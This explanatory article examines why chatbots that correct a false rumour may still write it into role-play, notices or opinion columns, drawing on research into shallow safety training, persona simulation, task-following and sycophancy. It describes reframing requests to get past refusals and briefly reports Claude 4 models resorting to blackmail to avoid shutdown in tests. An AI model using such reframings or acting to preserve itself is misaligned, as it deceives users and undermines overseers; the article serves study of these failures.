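# Why chatbots that answer factual questions correctly may still write misinformation on request: role-play, "concerned citizen" framing and opinion text

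## Direct questions, reframed requests and how a chatbot can respond

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer written messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are statistical systems that build text one fragment at a time. People ask chatbots factual questions and also have them write letters, speeches, stories and posts. A chatbot may correctly call a rumour false when a user asks about it, then write a confident newspaper column that presents the same rumour as true. Misinformation means false or unsupported claims that someone presents as true, whatever the intent; disinformation covers only deliberate deception.

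### How a model comes to answer, write and refuse

Developers first train a model to predict text. They give it a vast body of text and adjust its internal settings until it becomes good at guessing which fragment comes next. Truth affects this training only indirectly. Physics textbooks and conspiracy forums both contain text to predict, and a model that can continue each in the matching style makes fewer errors than one that can continue only the textbooks. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, describes the resulting "base model" as a system that completes text and does not follow instructions. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI asked the base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced more writing assignments of the same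 sort.

The same paper described a method for turning such a model into an assistant, and developers still use versions of it. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each request. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the first model further to produce outputs that the second scored highly. The contractors labelled 45.6% of the prompts used for the rankings as requests to generate text and 12.4% as open questions.

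On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the new models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Yet when someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises, so the models' truthfulness had not extended to such questions. These models are long out of date, but the explanation still applies. A model can learn to respond well to one kind of request without learning to respond well to a similar kind.

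Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in training and left the refusal of harmful requests to future work. They wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that the models mostly did what the user said. Developers later used separate examples to teach models to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to decline, depending on the user's apparent intent. The company taught GPT-5 three responses: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays within the safety rules, and a refusal that points the user elsewhere. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for both safety and helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, so an answer that scores zero for safety gets no reward, however useful it is. The paper's examples of safety categories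 include illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy, but an everyday falsehood in a letter to the editor does not obviously belong to any of them.

The separation between these lessons is easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers published the training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list about 2.27 million prompts for the first round of instruction training of their smaller reasoning model. Roughly 90,000 of them, or 4%, concern safety. Some 450,000 teach conversation and the exact following of instructions, and most of the rest is mathematics and code. A model can improve on one part without improving on another. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the smaller Olmo 3 models from stage to stage on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the base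 model to 3.9% for the finished instruction-following version, but it rose during the stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The cause is hard to identify because the stages differ in both data and method. Ettinger and colleagues' own safety tests show the reasoning version improving slightly at that same stage, so the rise depends partly on what one measures.

### One false claim, five requests

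Suppose the council of Pellworth, an invented town, has put up new street lamps, and there is a false rumour that the lamps cause hair loss.

A user can bring the claim about the lamps to a chatbot in several ways. In a direct question, the user asks neutrally whether the lamps cause hair loss. In a leading question, the user assumes that they do and asks for details, such as how many weeks it takes before hair starts to fall out. In a reframed request, the user makes a request that would have the chatbot assert the claim through a role, a stated identity or a writing task, instead of asking about it. In role-play, the user asks the chatbot to speak as a Pellworth barber who is certain that the lamps are to blame. A stated identity is whatever users say about themselves, for example that they are worried residents who want a notice to warn the neighbours. For an opinion text, the user asks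 for a one-sided argument, such as a newspaper column demanding that the council take the lamps down because they are making people bald.

The chatbot can refuse the task, correct the false claim by saying that it is false, or comply without correcting it. A chatbot that corrects the claim may or may not also do the task. If it writes the requested text, it matters whether the correction appears inside that text or beside it.

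| Request | Refusal | Correction | Correction within the text | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Declines to discuss the lamps | Answers that the lamps do not cause hair loss | Same as correction, since the answer is the whole text | Answers that they do |
| Leading question | Declines to answer | Rejects the premise, then perhaps lists real causes of hair loss | Explains how the lamps work and, in the course of it, that their light does not make hair fall out | Gives a number of weeks |
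| Role-play as a barber | Declines the part | Steps out of the part to say that the claim is false | The barber blames the lamps and a customer, a doctor, puts him right | The barber blames the lamps and nobody contradicts him |
| Notice for a worried resident | Declines to write it | Tells the resident that the claim is false and suggests seeing a doctor about any hair loss | The notice tells neighbours about the rumour and that it is untrue | The notice warns neighbours that the lamps cause hair loss |
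| Opinion column | Declines to write it | Adds a note to the user that the hair-loss claim is false | The column attacks the lamps on other grounds and calls the rumour unfounded | The column presents hair loss as a fact |

A note beside the column informs the user but not the people who read the column in the paper. A column with a general caution, such as advice to consult a doctor, still counts as compliance because the caution doesn't identify the claim as false. Refusal has drawbacks too. A chatbot that won't play a deluded barber in a village comedy has declined a legitimate request, which is called over-refusal, and one that won't discuss the lamps at all leaves the worried resident just as worried.

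A correction may also be too weak to work. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, in five languages. Some prompts simply asked the models to check a false statement. In others, a student or professor asked for search terms, study resources or papers about it. The researchers marked every phrase that refuted the statement outright, questioned it indirectly, praised it or confirmed it. When asked for search terms, resources or papers, the models pushed back in 65.3% of responses, and typically fewer than half of the responses that pushed back contained an outright refutation. Of all responses to these requests, 29.4% mixed pushback with affirmation. A study with 300 people suggested that readers can still believe the false statement after reading such answers. A reply that calls the Pellworth theory an interesting concern, on which the evidence is perhaps not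 conclusive, would be a weak correction of this kind.

If a chatbot answers the direct question wrongly, ignorance is enough to explain its false column. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with that model, describes a test that makes this distinction. The testers ask whether a made-up concept exists, and separately ask a question that presumes it does. They count the model as "dishonest" only if it identifies the concept as made up in the first case but goes along with it in the second. A model that accepts the concept both times is wrong but consistent. The test covers only leading questions, so measuring the gap for reframed requests would require a similar pairing of a direct question with a request for role-play or an opinion column.

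Those requests raise a difficulty that direct questions do not. When the chatbot answers a direct question, it makes a sincere assertion, meaning a statement in its own voice that it offers as true. The barber's lines in the village comedy are not sincere assertions, and everyone in the audience knows that. The column is harder to classify because the chatbot writes it for the user to sign, and the user may believe all of it or none of it. Neighbours who find the notice on a lamp post have no sign that anyone is playing a part.

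### Opinion and false fact

An opinion column can criticise the lamps without misinforming anyone. It can say that they are ugly and cost too much, that the old ones had charm and that the council should have asked residents first. It can also leave out every opposing argument, since readers expect opinion columns to be one-sided. The column misinforms when it includes statements that someone could check and find false. Calling the lamps too expensive is a judgement, but giving a price three times the real one is an error or a lie, and so is the hair-loss claim.

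An unsubstantiated premise, a factual claim that the user presents as settled without adequate evidence, falls between the two. Suppose the user wants the column to mention that the lamps have driven the bats from the church tower, but nobody has counted the bats. The chatbot has no grounds to call this false. It could write the claim as a worry, ask the user for evidence, or state it as fact. Only stating it as fact would be misinformation in the sense used here. True statements can also mislead. For example, a column might accurately report that three residents have lost hair since the lamps went up. Such cases are common in real opinion writing, and a test that scores answers against a list of known falsehoods will mostly miss them.

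### NewsGuard's tests

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran an early and much-cited test of this behaviour in January 2023. In *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023) took 100 false narratives from the company's catalogue of 1,131 and asked ChatGPT for articles, essays and scripts that advanced them. Many requests specified a voice, such as an anti-vaccine activist, a partisan commentator or a state-run news agency. ChatGPT produced false text for 80 of the 100. Some responses added falsehoods that the request had not mentioned, or cited scientific studies that the analysts could not find. Others included a sensible caution, but typically after several paragraphs of falsehoods, and a user could easily delete it. ChatGPT refused some requests, and in one case it explained that the claim about a former president had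 been debunked.

The figure of 80 counts the falsehoods the analysts eventually obtained, after as many as five tries for some narratives, so it does not estimate how often a single request would succeed. Brewster and colleagues also wrote that they meant to show what ill-intentioned people could do with the tool, not to model an ordinary user's experience. They added that ChatGPT frequently gave accurate information when used like a search engine. This is an early example of the gap between answering questions correctly and writing misinformation on request, although the test did not pair each narrative with a direct question. Two months later, Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4, the next model, had advanced all 100 narratives. Both models are now outdated, and neither result is strong evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

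NewsGuard went on to test the leading chatbots regularly. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* puts ten provably false claims to each chatbot in three styles, which represent different kinds of user. The innocent prompt asks about the claim neutrally. The leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details. The malign prompt is written to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The first two styles match the direct question and the leading question. The third only partly matches reframed requests, since Pellworth's worried resident means no harm and is not trying to get around safeguards. Analysts rate each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation, and they count a false claim repeated with only a caveat as misinformation.

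The published rates combine the three prompt styles, so they do not by themselves show how large the gap is between accurate answers and false texts. These rates include 35% for 2025 in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) and more than 28% for January 2026 in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Some observers object that the leading and malign prompts are meant to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard accepts this description in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* and defends the choice because some real users have an agenda and others want propaganda.

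Researchers and developers explain the gap in four ways. The first is that safety training makes a model react to the wording of a request, so it may reject a false claim in one form but repeat it in another. The second is that the chatbot is doing the task or playing the part the user gave it, so the false text doesn't show what it would assert in its own voice. The third is that writing a one-sided text on request is legitimate work, as it is for a human speechwriter, and some developers' rules on persuasive writing rest on a similar idea. The fourth is that tests overstate the problem. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives this view some support, since chatbots did well on its 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives.

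## The view that safety training reacts to the wording of a request

A model learns to refuse from examples of requests that it should refuse. On this view, it learns mostly what those requests look like, and it refuses only new requests that resemble them closely enough. An outright request for propaganda to frighten the people of Pellworth is much like the training examples, while a request for a notice to warn the neighbours about the street lamps looks like many harmless requests for notices. The model is likely to refuse only the first, even though both texts could contain the same false claim and reach the same people.

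### Safety training covers fewer kinds of request than the model understands

*Jailbroken* (2023) made an early version of this argument. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, uses far more varied material than safety training does, so the model picks up many abilities that safety training doesn't cover. It can write a parish newsletter or an angry letter to the council without specific training, but it may need separate training to learn when not to. Safety prompts make up a small share of Olmo 3's training data, which gives an idea of the imbalance.

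The same training examples can also fit more than one rule equally well. A model that sees a hundred refusals of requests for fake health news could learn to avoid spreading falsehoods, or to decline whenever a request mentions fake news. Anthropic says this is one reason training on demonstrations can fail to carry over to new cases, and proposes first training models on documents that explain the principles behind the desired behaviour.

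The company had found a gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When testers had the models act on their own with software tools in invented dilemmas, the models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that models tend to fall back on patterns from pretraining in situations that safety training covers poorly. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios very like the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas, a quite different situation, worked equally well with much less data. These experiments did not involve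 misinformation, but they show that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and that how it is taught affects how far it carries over.

Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney reported on the university's website in September 2025 that several chatbots refused direct requests for disinformation but complied when the researchers reframed the requests.

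### The first few tokens of an answer

Tian and Rizoiu took their explanation from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), the main technical basis for this view. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is often a word or part of one. Before producing each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Safety training changes these probabilities, and researchers can measure how much it changes them at the first token of an answer, at the second, and so on.

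Qi and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model, respectively, give to token v, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the two models agree completely, D is zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "I", which would begin a refusal, and "Sure". If the safety-trained model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 1.76. If the safety-trained model gives them 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 50% each, D is only about 0.02.

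The researchers took 330 harmful instructions and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each. They then compared what the safety-trained and base versions of two small models, Llama-2 and Gemma, predicted at each token position in these answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on, when the safety-trained version predicted the next token almost as if it had had no safety training.

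The openings of the refusals were also very uniform. Llama-2's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from pretraining that text beginning with an apology and a refusal usually goes on refusing. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the way its answers begin.

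Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the answers used in training. People who write example answers don't write ones that start by helping with a crime and then stop. When training instead scores answers that the model produces itself, nearly all its answers to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal, so it is almost never trained to stop halfway. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Given the start of an answer, the base model can already predict the rest with some confidence, so training on refusals mostly changes how it predicts their opening tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds a weaker training signal at later tokens, partly because they influence fewer subsequent predictions than early tokens do.

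On this view, the Pellworth requests may get past safety training because a refusal is an unlikely way to begin the text they ask for. A newspaper column begins with a headline, and the comedy begins with a barber sweeping his floor. Once the answer is past the first few tokens, where safety training has most of its effect, the model writes much as its base version would, in whatever style fits. The false claim may not come up until the third paragraph, after the cost of the lamps and the charm of the old ones, when safety training has little effect. This is an inference from the results of Qi and colleagues, who measured answers to openly harmful instructions, not columns or comedies.

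### What deeper training changed

The same team tried to make the effect of safety training extend further into a response. They further trained the chat version of Llama-2 on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model practised refusing from the start. The other half, it practised switching to a refusal after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The researchers mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to keep its other behaviour from changing.

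After retraining, the model diverged much more from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers. The researchers also tested whether the model would continue a harmful answer once it had been started. Given the first five harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases and the retrained one in 2.8%. Given 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model was slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers judged better fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

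These are large improvements from very little data, but Qi and colleagues warned that the method might fail against attacks designed with it in mind. They also found that someone could still undo much of the safety training by training the model further on harmful examples. The method is also limited for misinformation because it trains the model to break off and refuse. A model that did this while writing a column against the council's lamps would spread less misinformation, but it also wouldn't give the council's critics a column about what the lamps cost.

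### What later work has confirmed and revised

The central measurement has held up, at least for models trained in the usual way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Other training methods produce different patterns. *ShallowDefend* has a model assess the request before it commits to an answer, and the effect of its training spreads across that assessment and peaks near the decision. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged method and measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position. The average between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a divergence that stays high throughout the response. Shallowness therefore seems to result from common training methods rather than being an unavoidable feature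 of language models. It is hard to say how far it affects ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the measurement requires their base models, which the developers don't release.

Refusals now rarely include the stock apology. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0–4% of those by models from early 2026. Across 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason. The stated reason is not necessarily why the model refused, but a theory based on two or three fixed opening phrases no longer describes the leading chatbots.

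The opening words matter even less in reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before they answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that these models tend to start with words like "Okay" whether or not they then refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) predicted the outcome in four open reasoning models from their internal state at the first token of the reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored between 0.84 and 0.95, while predictions from the first word alone were close to chance. The outcome rarely changed after about the first 20% of the reasoning. The decision to refuse therefore still comes early, as Qi and colleagues' work would suggest, but it no longer depends on the opening word. It forms as the model finishes processing the request, so the whole request could have influenced it.

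In some other reasoning models, the decision seems less settled. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal signal of refusal and found that it dropped sharply just before the answer began in models with poor safety records, but dropped little or not at all in better ones. Lyu and colleagues showed that an answer can turn harmful even after a long refusal, so making refusals deeper is not a complete fix.

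Other findings more seriously challenge the emphasis on wording. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, separated harmful requests from ones that merely contain alarming words and found that refusal in small open models mainly followed the harm, though wording had a smaller effect. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that a model's internal signal that a request is harmful and its signal to refuse don't always occur together. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer goes on. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even while that signal is present.

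Even if a model refuses requests because of their meaning, it may respond to only a small part of that meaning. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the internal activity of an Olmo 3 model between matched requests to see which parts affected its decisions. The model's moral judgements drew on a broad range of moral information, but its refusals responded to little more than a single signal of harm. The experiment covered only 42 pairs of requests, and a Llama model's refusals did draw on broad moral content. Still, the result suggests a better version of the view, that safety training may miss requests because of their subject as much as their wording. For example, a column that blames street lamps for baldness is false but not obviously harmful, so a model whose refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm might write it even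 for a user who asked for it without any disguise.

### Why the correction disappears too

All of this concerns refusals. When someone asks a chatbot whether the Pellworth lamps cause hair loss, it says no. The column lacks this correction, and a theory of refusal doesn't explain why. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found that corrections were also missing in routine tasks where refusal was never in question. Such a theory can explain why the chatbot agreed to write the column, but the chatbot could have agreed and still left the rumour out or added a note that it's false.

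Holders of the view can reply that models also learn through training to correct false claims in response to certain forms of request. Developers train models to answer questions truthfully, and a question about the lamps resembles the examples used in that training. A request for a column instead resembles training examples of column writing, where a good answer is lively, well organized and on the side the user chose. Ouyang and colleagues' model showed a similar gap when it offered theories about eating socks.

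Experiments support the idea that models can respond to the form of a sentence rather than its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 models on facts in which each subject had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, and gave the same answers 93% of the time when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. When they put the facts into another subject's pattern, accuracy fell to 40%. The researchers deliberately built the link between pattern and subject into the training data, and they tested the recall of facts, not the correction of rumours. They also found signs of similar links in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which they had not trained this way. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the difference in correction between requests to check a false statement and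 requests to supply information about it was smaller for the Qwen 3.5 models than for the others, as one would expect if training affects this difference.

This reply is plausible, but it turns a theory about safety training into a theory about training in general. It also needs evidence that the missing correction is a failure to generalize, since a chatbot might leave the correction out because it has correctly learned what people want from an opinion column. Researchers could test this by training a model to correct false claims in letters, then asking it for speeches and stories. If the corrections appeared only in letters, that would be good evidence that the model had tied correction to the letter form. Training methods that judge the finished answer instead of the user's apparent intent, like the one Yuan and colleagues describe, should depend less on how a request looks, but they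 will penalize the false column only if the grader counts an everyday falsehood as a fault.

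## The view that the chatbot is doing the task or playing the part it was given

A chatbot may leave the correction out of the Pellworth column because it has correctly inferred what kind of text the user wants. The user wanted a column against the street lamps, and defending them would make the column worse. On this explanation, the omission is not caused by a safeguard failing to trigger. The model could be simulating a character who believes the rumour, treating the rumour as part of a writing assignment, or leaning towards what the user seems to believe. More than one of these mechanisms can affect the same answer, but they lead to different predictions about which requests will go wrong.

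### Simulating a character

A model that has learned to predict novels, interviews and forum posts has learned to continue text in the voice of whoever is speaking. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used this to explain how chatbots behave. In the simplest kind of chatbot, the developer places a short hidden script before the user's message. The script describes a helpful assistant and includes a few lines of sample conversation. The model continues it with what such an assistant would most plausibly say. Asked for the capital of France, the character answers "Paris" because a knowledgeable assistant would. The conversation then adds to the description and can override it, so users can move the model into a different role, whether or not they mean to.

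The model need not settle on one character at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compared this to a chatbot playing twenty questions without picking an object, giving only answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a request for a Pellworth column leaves open whether the columnist is careful or credulous, and an opening paragraph about bald neighbours makes the careful one much less likely. The researchers concluded that a chatbot has no true voice behind the parts it plays. However, they were writing about base models, and they said it was unclear how far the idea applied after further training.

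Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, later extended the idea to finished chatbots. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If they are right, a chatbot's honesty is mainly a trait of the Assistant. The same model can also produce dishonest or mistaken characters.

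Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. Models trained to do this in response to ordinary programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that adding flaws unasked suggests a malicious character, while adding them on request suggests one that follows instructions. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. By the same reasoning, a model could learn to write false columns on request without becoming less truthful when asked a direct question.

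The Assistant also differs measurably from other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost. Another model judged whether each answer was in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, over the in-character answers. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself, then looked for the dimension along which the roles varied most. In all three models, this dimension ran from fantastical characters to roles such as analyst and reviewer. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was about 0.03 from the analyst and reviewer end.

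The researchers then defined a direction that separates the Assistant from the other characters:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity in the other roles

The model's activity during any new answer can be measured along this direction, and a low value means the model is working less like the Assistant and more like another character. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by changing this value. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger, someone who finds faults in software, it still gave its own name when asked. After the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the activity from falling below a value typical of the Assistant. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% when requests assigned the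 model a harmful character, with no loss on tests of ability.

A request for a Pellworth barber who is certain about the lamps should therefore move the model away from the Assistant, and the barber blames the lamps because he believes they are to blame. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The barber's lines would count as lies under this definition, even though they are not sincere assertions. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false content whatever produced it.

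Some of the Assistant's restraint carries over to text it isn't writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document formatted as instructions for making a biological weapon, with no conversation around it, and the model always changed the subject. They also had it continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between a harmless puzzle and a plan for mass poisoning. The model chose the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many variations of this test, its base model typically gave the two sides about equal odds. Training can evidently instil some limits that hold whoever is speaking, but these examples involve mass murder, and a model is unlikely to resist writing a rumour about hair loss as strongly.

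### Doing the task

A user who asks a chatbot to proofread a neighbour's notice gives it no character to play. The task is to fix the spelling and commas, and a chatbot can do that perfectly while leaving in the false claim about hair loss. A request for a draft works similarly. The user specifies the length, the tone and the point to make, so the goal becomes a good draft, and the false claim is part of the material. Training encourages this because it partly teaches models to follow instructions exactly.

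Chen and colleagues isolated this mechanism with 300 false claims. They gave each claim to eight models, first by itself and then inside an ordinary work request that gave some background, described the output and discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone but only 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most resistant model, corrected 98.7% and 79.7%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 90% of the claims it corrected when they stood alone went uncorrected inside a task.

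These percentages probably exaggerate how often a single, typical request would go wrong. The researchers prepared up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and the median number of tries needed to suppress a correction ranged from one to four across the models. The instruction against extra comments also matters, because a model that obeys it is following the task, but Pellworth's worried resident never gave that instruction. Newer models have since replaced the eight tested, though the large differences among those eight suggest that a developer's training choices matter more here than general ability. Several models that corrected more than 90% of the claims when given them alone were among the worst at correcting them inside a task.

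The work on the Assistant Axis helps separate task-following from character simulation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models drifted only slightly during help with code or writing, and stayed within the Assistant's usual range. They moved much further away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Individual requests for editing and other well-defined tasks kept a model near the Assistant end of the axis, while requests to write in a particular author's voice moved it away.

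A chatbot that proofreads the Pellworth notice is probably still playing the Assistant, so a change of character can't explain the missing correction. For an opinion column, whether the chatbot takes on another character may depend largely on how the user asks. "Write 400 words against the lamps" gives the chatbot a task, while adding "write it as a furious old resident would" also asks for a voice.

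### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to favour what the user appears to believe over what is true. Unlike role-play, it is a fault in the Assistant itself. Anthropic's *persona vectors* discusses flattering users and making up facts as unwanted changes in a model's character, and describes patterns of internal activity that control such traits. The usual explanation is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that agree with them, so the model learns to seek approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes instead that models learn to use information in the request and give the user's position too much weight. In its tests, models were more likely to adopt a suggested answer when the request described the source as more accurate. A chatbot might therefore agree with the worried resident to please him, or because it treats his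 account of falling hair as evidence.

The way a user phrases a wrong answer can strongly affect whether a chatbot adopts it. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers. They asked each question alone and with a right or wrong answer suggested by the user, in 21 phrasings. Average accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, when the user presented a wrong answer as something "we" think and asked what "we" think the answer is. It fell by 16 points when the user attributed the wrong answer to an expert. Confident suggestions had more influence than hesitant ones, and larger models adopted wrong answers less often.

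Claims of status made little difference. Accuracy varied by no more than two points between phrasings of the same kind, whether users called themselves experts, said they were not, or said they would be evaluating the response. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) likewise found that a stated opinion triggers sycophancy regardless of the expertise the user claims. If this holds for writing tasks, calling oneself a concerned citizen of Pellworth should matter mainly because it implies a belief about the lamps. But both results concern answers to questions, and a request to write a notice gives a model other reasons to repeat the claim.

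The label "sycophancy" can make these other reasons easy to miss. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) lists several kinds that earlier researchers identified, including "mimicry", in which a response repeats the user's mistake. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) includes "premise endorsement", or accepting a flawed assumption and building on it. By that definition, the false column is sycophantic even if the user's beliefs had no effect on it. To test whether they did, a researcher would have to change the belief and keep the task the same. For example, one user could say that the lamps are making people bald, while another says that the rumour is nonsense but the debating society has assigned them that side.

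### What each mechanism predicts

If only one mechanism were at work, the Pellworth requests should turn out as follows.

| Request | Character simulation | Task-following | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral direct question | Accurate answer | Accurate answer | Accurate answer |
| Question from a user who firmly believes the rumour | Accurate answer | Accurate answer | More likely to agree with the user |
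| Scene with a barber who is certain about the lamps, for a user who finds the rumour silly | The barber blames the lamps | The barber blames the lamps, as the scene requires | A correction, in the scene or beside it |
| Scene with a lighting engineer, for a user who believes the rumour | The engineer rejects the rumour | Depends on the plot the user asks for | The engineer supports the rumour |
| Proofreading a neighbour's notice | Correction, since the Assistant is still speaking | The claim stands | The claim stands only if the user seems to believe it |
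| Column blaming the lamps for hair loss, for a user who calls the rumour nonsense | Depends on the columnist's voice | The claim stands | Correction |
| Request for text with a reminder to be accurate | Little change in the character's lines | Correction becomes much more likely | Little change, or a worse result |

A reminder to be accurate should help most with task-following, because it adds accuracy to the things that make the draft good, alongside length and tone. In role-play, the reminder is ambiguous. A barber who got the facts right would no longer be the character the user asked for, and the model might interpret the reminder as a request to portray the character faithfully. Asking for a factual note after the scene should work better, since the Assistant would write the note rather than the barber.

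With sycophancy, the user's belief is still in the prompt after the reminder is added. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates. It found that telling them to avoid sycophancy sometimes increased it, while prompting them to reason through counterfactuals brought it close to zero in most cases. An instruction to check whether street lamps cause baldness is more specific than one to avoid sycophancy, so it may work better.

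If safety training reacts to wording, a chatbot should resist more when a user openly asks for a column promoting a false rumour than when the user presents the same job as routine. If task-following is the whole explanation, openness should make no difference, and a reminder should help with most wordings, not only those that resemble the requests on which the model learned to correct false claims.

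### Whether "playing a part" explains anything

Critics can object that this explanation fits any result. A chatbot that writes the false column is playing a columnist, and one that adds a correction is playing an honest assistant. Shanahan and colleagues' phrase "role-play all the way down" covers both. The theory can also explain strange errors. When Claude Haiku 4.5 called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then immediately called it correct, Marks and colleagues suggested that the model was trying to portray the Assistant but had contradictory ideas about the character. That may be right, but few observations could then count against the theory, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete it is. Even a full transcript may not settle the question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it can be unclear whether a model is consciously role-playing,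 knowingly writing fiction or treating an invented situation as real.

Defenders can reply that different causes should produce different behavior, some of which can be observed without looking inside the model. Shanahan and colleagues suggested regenerating the answer to the same question many times. A model that is making things up should give varied answers, such as saying that the hair falls out after three weeks, then ten, then six. One that learned a wrong fact in training should keep giving the same answer. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation, but asking the same question in other contexts can expose it.

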